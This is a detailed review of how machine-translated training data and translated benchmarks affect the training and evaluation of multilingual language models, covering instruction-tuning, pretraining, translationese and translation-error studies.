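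Adding machine-translated pairs to OCNLI's native Chinese training data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 2.6 points in the 2020 experiment but only 0.7 in the 2021 one, and raised XLM-R's by 1.1. XLM-R did better with untranslated English, reaching 82.2% when trained on native Chinese plus 1.3 million English pairs, compared with 80.3% on native Chinese plus the translated set. The English set was more varied and more than three times as large, so the absence of translation alone does not explain its advantage.

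### Newer comparisons

These comparisons of fine-tuned models date from 2019 to 2024, and more recent work uses native tests to study other stages of training. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) tests models pre-trained on machine-translated text, measuring how well they predict native Indonesian and Tamil text, whether they prefer grammatical sentences, and how they perform on native tasks such as inference and sentiment analysis.

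In a 2026 Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a fine-tuned model scored 0.6 points higher than the base model when the machine-translated problems were included. They recommend checking benchmarks that include such problems against a small human-translated set, which "costs almost nothing". This check can reveal a shared machine-translation style, but it cannot show how the models would do on problems written by Greek teachers, because the human-translated problems still come from English.

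## Large language models trained on translated text

Current large language models usually answer benchmark questions from instructions alone, without training on the benchmark's own data, but their training data can still include translated text from two earlier stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests and answers.

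Many of the tests are still professional translations. XQuAD remains in use, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems that people translated from English. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and in 2024 OpenAI released MMMLU, a professional translation of it into 14 languages. A model can therefore still learn from machine translations and be scored on human ones, as with XNLI in 2018.

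### Native and translated instruction data

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared native and translated instruction data. Their native data consisted of 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese examples from Aya, a collection in which volunteers wrote requests and answers in their own languages. For the translated data, they took equal numbers of examples from Aya's English part and translated them separately with Google Translate and with Command R, a language model from Cohere.

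They tuned eight base models on each version, one language at a time: Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Gemma, and five sizes of Qwen 1.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All are far weaker than current models. The native and translated examples also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of content.

Three of the tests are native. TyDi QA has questions that Russian speakers wrote about articles, while CMMLU and C-Eval are exams drawn from Chinese sources. The others come from English. Averaging the published scores over the eight models gives:

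| Test (measure) | Origin of the test | Native tuning data | Translated by Cohere | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, Russian (F1) | Native | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| CMMLU, Chinese (accuracy) | Native | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| XQuAD (exact match) | Human translation | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| MGSM (exact match) | Human translation | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | Machine translation | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

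Training on native data gives the best score for all eight models on CMMLU and XQuAD, and for five of them on TyDi QA. The C-Eval results, which the paper shows only as a chart, also mostly favour native data. On MGSM and machine-translated MMLU, no kind of data is consistently ahead. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, and its scores vary widely. Gemma 7B scored 18.8% in Chinese with native data, 19.6% with Cohere's translations and 31.6% with Google's.

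The tuning data can also change how models rank. On TyDi QA, Qwen 7B scores highest when tuned on native data, Gemma 7B when tuned on Cohere's translations, and Qwen 14B when tuned on Google's. On XQuAD, Qwen 1.8B beats the much larger Gemma 7B by 3.6 points after tuning on native data, but trails it by 4.0 or 5.3 points after tuning on translated data, depending on the translator. On CMMLU, where the models' scores are further apart, all eight models stay in the same order.

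### Why a translated test can miss the difference

Instruction data translated from English contains little about Chinese law or history. Tests translated from English also contain few questions on these subjects, so a model trained on the translated data loses hardly any points for the gap, whereas CMMLU does include such questions. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure any stiff or unnatural phrasing the model has learned, because it only has to pick an option.

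The contrast is weaker than the table suggests, because the MMLU row averages three languages and CMMLU covers only Chinese. In Chinese alone, native data leads by 1.5 points on machine-translated MMLU and by 2.7 on CMMLU, so the translated test reduces the measured difference but doesn't eliminate it.

Scores on XQuAD differ greatly between models trained on native and translated data, even though the test set is itself a translation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its format, which requires the model to write the answer itself. Overlong answers do not fully explain the gap, because training on native data still gives a score of 45.4% on a lenient measure that accepts any response containing the reference answer, compared with 32.9% and 37.5% for the translated versions.

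The gap may arise partly because the team translated each request and its answer separately. An answer that quoted the request in English may no longer quote it exactly, and a model trained on such pairs could learn to reword a passage where XQuAD requires copying. The paper does not test this. It also doesn't compare the kinds of tasks in the native and English parts of Aya, and differences between them could explain the gap too.

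The paper also reports that the advantage of native data grows with a model's score, strongly on XQuAD and weakly on CMMLU and TyDi QA. It correlates the native-data score, S(native), with the difference

ΔS = S(native) − ½ × [S(Cohere) + S(Google)]

Because S(native) appears in both quantities, random variation in it alone would produce some positive correlation. The finding is therefore less reliable than the averages in the table.

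Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters who translates the test by comparing the Spanish and Chinese parts of MMMLU with ChatGPT's translations of the same questions. The five larger models' scores on the two versions differ by at most 1.2 points. In Spanish, the machine-translated version is slightly easier in all 15 comparisons, a difference in the same direction as on XNLI but far smaller. The team concludes that good machine translation can match professional work for extending a test to new languages. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions in these two languages, but the experiment provides little evidence about languages with weaker translation software.

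### Translation defects or missing local content

Translated instructions can be worse either because translation damaged the text or because they cover the wrong things. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese data into English and back. This keeps the original content but adds defects from two translations. The table gives averages for the five larger models.

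| Tuning data | CMMLU, Chinese | TyDi QA, Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 59.4 | 31.0 |
| Native, round trip with Cohere | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| Native, round trip with Google | 58.6 | 29.4 |
| Translated from English by Cohere | 56.5 | 30.1 |
| Translated from English by Google | 56.2 | 27.1 |

Round-trip translation of the training data lowers CMMLU scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, and replacing Chinese content with English content lowers them by another 1.6 to 2.5. Models trained on round-trip data score higher than those trained on English-origin data in all ten comparisons. On TyDi QA, round-trip data gives better results with Google translation and worse results with Cohere, but mixed results are not surprising with only 423 training examples. The paper concludes that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation defects. The results on Chinese exam questions support this,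 at least if "knowledge" includes everything else that differs between the two sets, such as the topics and types of request.

### A lower learning rate, or more languages

Developers who have only translated data could try to limit its influence. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Separately, they tuned on eight languages at once, with 241 examples from each. The table gives the average for native data, then the average for the two translated versions.

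| Test | Original settings | Lower learning rate | Eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | 53.6 / 50.9 | 53.4 / 53.4 | 54.0 / 53.5 |
| TyDi QA | 28.3 / 26.1 | 25.0 / 25.2 | 28.9 / 25.8 |
| XQuAD, exact match | 25.1 / 17.5 | 19.9 / 19.4 | 28.8 / 20.6 |
| Open-ended questions, out of 250 | 166 / 121 | Not tested | 150 / 124 |

According to the paper, these methods can close the gap on structured tasks, such as multiple-choice exams, but not on generative tasks, in which the model writes its answer. Multilingual tuning, for example, nearly closes the gap on CMMLU but leaves a gap of about eight points on XQuAD.

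At the lower learning rate, the XQuAD difference between native and translated data shrinks to half a point, which doesn't fit the paper's description of it as always large. The difference shrinks mostly because native data loses its benefit, not because translated data catches up, so lowering the learning rate is hardly a remedy.

In the CMMLU row, all three kinds of data give about 53.4% at the lower rate, where tuning barely changes a model. At the original rate, models tuned on native data score almost the same, while those tuned on translated data score 2.5 points lower. The native examples apparently taught the models few new facts about China. More likely, the translated examples made the models worse at using what they already knew.

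### How the judge changes the result

Open-ended questions have no reference answer, so Chen and colleagues had two language models rate each response from 1 to 5. With 50 questions per language, totals run from 50 to 250. One set of questions was written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and human translators produced the other from English. The table averages the eight models' scores at the original settings.

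| Questions | Judge | Native tuning data | Translated by Cohere | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 166 | 122 | 120 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 155 | 154 | 156 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 160 | 165 | 156 |
| Native | Command R+ | 159 | 160 | 160 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, training on native data comes out about 45 points ahead on the translated questions. Command R+'s ratings show no difference on the same questions, and neither judge's ratings show a clear difference on the native questions. The claim that open-ended questions expose translated training data therefore depends on one judge's ratings of one set of questions. The paper notes that nobody outside the companies that built these judges knows what data they were trained on, which may include translated instructions.

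### Pretraining on translated text

Pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning, so translation could have a larger effect on it. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English web text into 36 languages. They then trained models of about two billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text.

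Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text finished about 15% higher than those trained on native text, on a suite of mostly translated tests. They reached the native models' final score after only 28 billion tokens. But the English source text had passed a strict quality filter, which the paper acknowledges could alone explain the gain. Each version was also trained only once.

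In a Norwegian comparison, whether native or translated training text gave better results depended on the test. Models trained on native text led throughout training on completing Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they also led on the average of 33 native and adapted tasks. Models trained on translated text moved ahead later in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. A developer who used only these two adapted tests would therefore choose the translated data.

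Subject matter may be part of the reason. For each test question, Idahl and colleagues found the 20 most similar documents in the two training collections combined. Of these documents, 82% came from the translated collection for the school science test ARC-Challenge, and 53% for the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. This suggests that text translated from English covers the topics of tests originally written in English, though it doesn't prove that the similarity raised the scores.

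The benchmarks also did not detect differences in fluency. Three Swedish models, each trained on the output of a different translation system, scored almost the same, although human raters had clearly ranked the systems. When a language model judged the models' free writing in five languages, its ratings roughly matched that ranking, and it rated every translated-text model at least as fluent as the native baseline. In blind comparisons, however, human readers preferred the native-trained model more often in five of six languages, though half of the 482 judgments were for Swedish.

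*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports a similar advantage on English-origin tests. In Indonesian, the best version of its model averaged 50.7%, compared with 49.4% for Sailor2, the strongest competitor. The lead came from ARC and HellaSwag, but Sailor2 scored higher on XCOPA and XStoryCloze.

However, models pretrained on native text do not always score higher on native tests. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* trained small models on Indonesian and Tamil text, fine-tuned them all on machine-translated task data and tested them on native items. The table gives the largest model's balanced accuracy (%), which counts each label equally.

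| Native test | Native pretraining | Machine-translated pretraining | Machine-translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Tamil inference | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

Models pretrained on translated text match or beat models pretrained on native text on most of these tests, but they score 9.5 points lower on toxicity, which requires recognising local insults and taboos. The fine-tuning data may have favoured the models pretrained on translated text, because it was also machine-translated. The study has no native fine-tuning data to check this.

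### Traces of the source language

In most of these experiments, the translated text came from English. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reverses the direction by training small English models, with 125 million parameters, on text that a language model had translated from 24 other languages. The study measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, and accuracy on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. It does not measure scores on multilingual benchmarks.

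With one gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English scored 75.4% on BLiMP. Models trained on the same amount of text translated into English scored between 69.0% (from Javanese) and 74.4% (from Swedish). Scores were higher when the source language was syntactically closer to English (a correlation of 0.61). Better translation quality was associated with lower perplexity but had no clear relation to grammar scores. With a tenth of the text, the differences in grammar scores nearly disappeared, and a few translated sets gave slightly higher scores than original English.

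Kunz also tested each model on text translated from the other languages. Models predicted translations from a syntactically similar language somewhat better, though the correlation was weak, at about −0.25. Translationese therefore differs by source language, and a model learns the difference. A benchmark translated from English may suit a model trained on text translated from English better than one trained on text translated from Russian, for example. Nobody has measured this effect in benchmark scores.

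### Translationese in what models write

Models can also produce translationese when they aren't asked to translate. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. For each language, they trained a classifier to tell native from human-translated text, mostly speeches in the European Parliament. The German and Spanish classifiers were more than 99% accurate. They then had the models write similar passages directly in each language.

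The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. Greek and Pashto output looked less translated, possibly because the models had seen less translated text in those languages. The classifier also labelled some English output as translated, so part of the signal comes from machine writing in general. On a cleaner set of speeches, this effect nearly disappeared in English but not in German.

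The clues are mostly small differences in how common words are used. German speakers use *auch* ("also") more often than translators do, and the models used it more like the translators. A native speaker who read a small sample of Gemini's German sentences labelled none of them as translated. This study doesn't measure benchmark scores either, and it leaves open whether the models copy translated training text or work partly in English internally.

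Other experiments do trace the effect to training data. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) found that a Norwegian model scored 94.2 for fluency when its first tuning stage used English examples and 91.0 when it used a machine translation of them. Kunz and colleagues found that smaller models often prefer a translated-sounding Swedish sentence to an idiomatic one, especially when also given the English source. Rewriting translated prompts is an alternative to collecting native data, and *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports much better results from it than from using the prompts unchanged.

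### What developers disclose

To correct a score for these effects, an outsider would need to know how much translated text a model was trained on, which languages it came from and which software translated it. Developers rarely disclose this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, notes that the developers of most existing models have not released their instruction data, and concludes that comparing instruction-tuned versions would therefore reveal little about the base models.

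Some smaller projects disclose more about their training data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that, because native digital text in Wolof is scarce, the developers translated public English instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly with Google Translate, then added native and bilingual material. This disclosure lets readers see that a translated Wolof test might overstate such a model's ability.

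Developers disclose more about the tests, many of which are still translated from English. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual instruction dataset, reports results on XQuAD, Belebele, MMLU, ARC and XStoryCloze. Chen and colleagues list the Llama 3 report among the many works whose multilingual findings are based on translated instructions, translated tests or both.

Even developers willing to disclose how much machine-translated text they trained on may not know the full amount, because web pages are seldom labeled as machine-translated. Kunz thinks the pretraining data of all leading models probably contains a large share of machine translation. Idahl and colleagues label their corpus as synthetic but warn that its text could still end up in the web data used to train future translation systems. Valentini and colleagues suggest studying models with documented pretraining data to find out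 whether translated training text causes the translationese in model output. For now, that rules out most of the models people use.

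## Translation errors and model rankings across many large models

Translation errors can lower every model's score by a similar amount or change the models' ranking. To see which happens, several teams have run existing models on translated tests, most of them machine-translated. The results can show how a faulty or unfamiliar question affects a score, but the teams trained no models for these comparisons, so the results give no direct evidence on whether translated training data helped a model.

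### Checking a machine-translated suite

Three related studies use EU20, a suite of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) searched the suite for errors that software can detect. In the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, 327 of the 10,042 items had an empty answer option in at least one language. The team suspects that DeepL mishandled options written as sentence fragments.

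The ARC prompts had another fault, unrelated to translation quality. In English, the solved examples in the prompt came from the same part of the benchmark as the question, easy or hard, but in the other languages they came from a mixture of the two. The examples could therefore account for part of any gap between English and the other languages on this version of ARC.

The team also rated the translations with xCOMET-XXL, a program that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.97 or 0.98 for ARC, depending on the language, but only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. Longer texts generally received lower ratings, and HellaSwag's texts are the longest, so its ratings may reflect length as well as errors.

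### How well software finds translation errors

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (May 2026), Thellmann and colleagues looked for the translation errors themselves. One Slovene item from MMLU asks whether two actions are morally wrong. The third and fourth options are "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" in English, but both are *Ni napačno, ni napačno* in Slovene, so a model can't tell them apart.

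Professional translators and linguists marked every error in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL then marked the same items. The table shows how well each agreed with the professionals, as an F1 score from 0 to 1. In the first column, two marked stretches of text match if their overlap covers at least 80% of the shorter one. The second column measures agreement only on whether an item contains any error.

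| Marker | Same stretch of text (F1) | Any error in the item (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Even the best marker often disagreed with the professionals about where the errors were, with agreement ranging from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovene. Only one professional worked on each language, so nobody knows how closely two professionals would have agreed.

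The second column matters more because the team's later analysis uses only whether an item contains an error. Its figures look better than they are, because the professionals marked about six stretches per item on average. Most items therefore probably contain an error, and even a program that flagged every item would score well. After correction for chance, agreement among the five automatic markers on which items were faulty was only 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

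### What a translation error costs

To estimate the cost of an error, the team took 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and compared how eight open models answered them in translation and in English. Simply comparing faulty items with clean ones would mislead, because a difficult question may also be difficult to translate. The team used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed:

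P(correct) = σ(aT + bS + cE + d)

T is 1 if the marker found a translation error in the item and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the marker found a fault in the English source, such as an ARC question that says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. The term d adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The regression compares answers to faulty and clean translations when the model did equally well on the English originals.

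When language models identify the translation errors, an error is associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. For errors identified by GPT-5.2, the estimated drop is 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 10.6. Among items that a model had answered correctly in English, the drop is 6.1 to 10.7 points. Errors in the English source are associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

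The estimates are similar even though the markers disagree so much, which is reassuring. But the markers could all be responding partly to something else, such as question length. Long questions have more room for translation errors, and a model's score may also drop more on them outside English for unrelated reasons. The regression does not adjust for length, and Thellmann and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

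Translation errors explain only part of the accuracy that models lose outside English. Overall, accuracy was 73.0% in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. GPT-5.2 found errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and multiplying this share by 6.8 points gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The paper also uses the regression to predict each model's score with every error removed. The predicted gains are smaller, at about 2 points using GPT-5.2's error marks, 1 using Llama 4's and 4 using Mistral-Large's. The paper does not explain why the two figures for GPT-5.2 differ. Based on the predictions, translation errors account for roughly a tenth to three tenths of the gap.

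Removing the errors leaves the predicted ranking of the eight models almost unchanged, and Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors mainly shift scores. But their equation nearly guarantees this result because it uses the same value of *a* for every model, so setting *T* to 0 raises all the predicted scores by a similar amount. To find out whether the errors lower some models' scores more than others, they would have had to estimate *a* for each model, or correct the translations and test again.

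### Correcting the items and testing again

In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) corrected translations and retested, though with only one model. They took 1,194 MMLU questions on miscellaneous topics, philosophy and US foreign policy, and translated them into Spanish once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered the English originals and both translations. Two experts then examined the questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish. The table gives totals across the three subjects.

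| Number of questions | Azure Translator | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in Spanish (93 were wrong in English) | 141 | 134 |
| Right in English, wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| Of these, faulty translation | 59 | 25 |
| Of these, right after correction | 34 | 14 to 16 |

The last cell is a range because the paper's count and percentage for one subject do not match. One of the faulty questions asks for an English landscape painter. Azure translated the correct option, John Constable, as "Juan Alguacil", because *alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. Another question asks about the "American multiplication table", an old expression for the growth of the US population. The expression has no Spanish equivalent, so correcting the translation could not fix the question.

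GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower in Spanish than in English with Azure's translations, and correcting them would recover 2.8 of those points. With ChatGPT's translations, corrections would recover about 1.3 of 3.4 points. These estimates are probably too high, because the experts looked only at questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish. GPT-4 also answered 21 of Azure's questions and 16 of ChatGPT's correctly in Spanish after failing them in English. Answers vary from run to run, so GPT-4 would have answered a few of the questions it missed only in Spanish correctly on a second attempt, without any correction.

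### Better automatic translations

In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) used language models to retranslate four benchmarks into up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe. Their software translates each question together with its answer options. Some modes produce several candidate translations, then either merge their best features or rank them and correct the winner. The ranking mode shows the candidates in a different order each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

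They tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on the new translations and on earlier, mostly automatic ones. On average, scores rose by 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. The team treats higher scores as a sign of better translation, but a flawed translation can also raise scores by giving away answers. One item in an earlier Ukrainian version of Winogrande did this through grammar, as in the Estonian machine translation. It says that wine might ruin a bed and a blanket, but that one of them "was not ruined", with a verb ending that fits only the word for "bed". The new version lists all the possible endings. Removing such clues should lower scores, which makes the rise on Winogrande more convincing.

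For Bulgarian, all four benchmarks also had an older version made with professional translators. The table shows how much higher or lower the four models scored on the new automatic version than on the professional one.

| Benchmark | Automatic minus professional (points) |
|---|---|
| ARC | +2.0 to +3.1 |
| HellaSwag | +1.1 to +2.2 |
| MMLU | −1.5 to +0.2 |
| Winogrande | −3.5 to −0.7 |

All four models scored higher on the professionally translated Winogrande, and three of the four scored higher on the professionally translated MMLU. Yukhymenko and colleagues conclude that some benchmarks in some languages still need human translators. Winogrande is plausibly one of them, since one wrong word ending can reveal or reverse an answer.

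The published scores also show that some models change rank when only the translation changes. Across 18 comparisons between the new translations and earlier ones, excluding the professional Bulgarian set, 16 of 108 model pairs change order (four models form six pairs in each comparison). Ten of these changes occur on Winogrande, where each question has two options and guessing yields 50%. Several models scored barely above that on the earlier translations, so their order there meant little. In Turkish, for example, Qwen 3 8B drops from joint first place to last, although its score falls by only 2.7 points, because the other three models rise by 5.5 to 7.

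On the other benchmarks, only 6 of 60 pairs change order, and the models in those pairs are at most 2.4 points apart on either translation. First place changes only on Ukrainian and Turkish MMLU, both times between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 8B. A better translation can change the order of models with nearly equal scores, but it rarely reverses a clear lead unless the earlier translation had pushed scores close to guessing.

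### Questions that assume Western knowledge

A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law after it has been accurately translated. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. Of these questions, 28% require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depend on geography, 84.9% concern North America or Europe.

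The team then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, separately on all the annotated questions, on the culturally specific ones, and on the rest. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed position on the culturally specific questions and 3.4 on the rest. In French, German and Spanish, Qwen 2.5 7B fell three places on the culturally specific questions.

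The gap between 5.7 and 3.4 comes partly from the sizes of the two subsets. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The 792 culturally specific questions are the other 28%, and a smaller set gives noisier scores. The subsets also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the culturally specific questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the culturally specific questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is strong in history and weak in physics would therefore change rank even if culture made no difference.

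Singh and colleagues also compared human and machine translations of the culturally specific questions in three languages. In French, models generally scored higher on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine version, while Aya Expanse 32B performed consistently on both. The team suggests that models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, but did not test this. Errors in the human translations, like those that invalidated many of XNLI's labels, could also explain the result. Either way, the choice of translator affected some models more than others, which the regression on EU20 does not account for.

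### Translated tests and native tests

A model ranking from a translated test matters most if it also holds for questions originally written in that language. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) checked this with 29 models, from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters. It compared DeepL translations of MMLU with native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

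They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a translated test ranks three models A, B, C and a native test ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three pairs are in the same order on both tests (A above B and A above C), and one pair (B and C) is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The study uses a version of the formula that allows for ties.

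The table lists the native tests by their agreement with translated MMLU in the same language. GPT-5.2 estimated how many questions need local or cultural knowledge. On a sample of 500, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91% of the time.

| Native test | Content | Local or cultural questions | Kendall's tau | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov, Swedish | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 5 |
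| Exam-ET, Estonian | School exams | 45% | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | Local exam questions | 69% | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz, Norwegian | Quizzes from the national broadcaster | 86% | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish Citizen Test | Citizenship and residence exams | 95% | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | Local exam questions | 17% | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 98% | 0.51 | 3 |

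The 29 models form 406 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank roughly 22 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.51 means about 100. The culturally specific and neutral parts of translated MMLU agreed with each other at 0.91 to 0.94, so Skolprov agrees with translated MMLU almost as well as those two parts agree with each other. Many of the pairs are easy to rank, though, since a model with 70 billion parameters usually beats one with 1 billion on any test. Someone choosing among the strongest models will learn more from the last column, which shows that in three of the seven comparisons the two tests share only three of their top five models.

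The two Swedish results help reconcile this study with the small effect of better translation. Both use the same 29 models and the same DeepL translation of MMLU, so the difference between their taus, 0.89 and 0.51, must come from the native tests rather than the quality of that translation. The ranking mostly holds when questions are retranslated because the knowledge they require is largely unchanged, but a test of different knowledge can reorder the models substantially, however good the translation is. The October study also reviews *MultiLoKo* (2025), which found gaps of more than 20 points between locally written and translated questions for some models and languages.

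### Whether the translated score adds information

Scores on two tests can correlate simply because large, capable models do well on both. Thellmann and colleagues therefore first predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its score on Belebele, the reading test, in the same language. They then added its score on translated MMLU and measured the increase in R², the share of the variation in native test scores that the prediction explains.

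An effect counted as robust if it was statistically significant, had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero, and remained positive and significant when any one of 17 model families was left out. A marginal effect was significant overall but failed one of the other checks. A null effect was not significant, and its interval included zero.

| Native test | Increase in R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
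| Skolprov, Swedish | 0.128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz, Norwegian | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET, Estonian | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Danish Citizen Test | 0.009 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.035 | Null |

The size of the increase depends partly on how much was left to explain. For Exam-ET, model size and reading score already accounted for 95.4% of the differences, so translated MMLU could add little. The increase for SwedishFacts is larger, but with only 29 models it could easily be chance. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has only 224 questions, and its effect was no longer significant when the team left out the Qwen models.

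Belebele is itself a translation from English and a multiple-choice test, so it is an imperfect measure of language proficiency. The team also repeated the analysis with each model's English MMLU score added as a control. Six of the seven effects were then significant, including the two that had been marginal, while the effect for SwedishFacts was again not significant. Translated MMLU therefore seems to provide some information about performance in the language that English MMLU does not.

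Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is most useful when it covers the same subjects as the native one. School and licensing exams overlap with MMLU in subjects such as biology and medicine, but MMLU contains little about Danish civic life or Swedish celebrities. The Norwegian quiz has a robust effect even though 86% of its questions are local or cultural, so the share of local questions alone does not determine how useful a translated test is.

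SwedishFacts fits this explanation, but it is also the only test in the study where models have to write the answer themselves instead of choosing from a list. Its low agreement could come from the Swedish content, the open format or both. Multiple-choice questions about the same Swedish facts, or open questions on general subjects, would separate the two possible causes.
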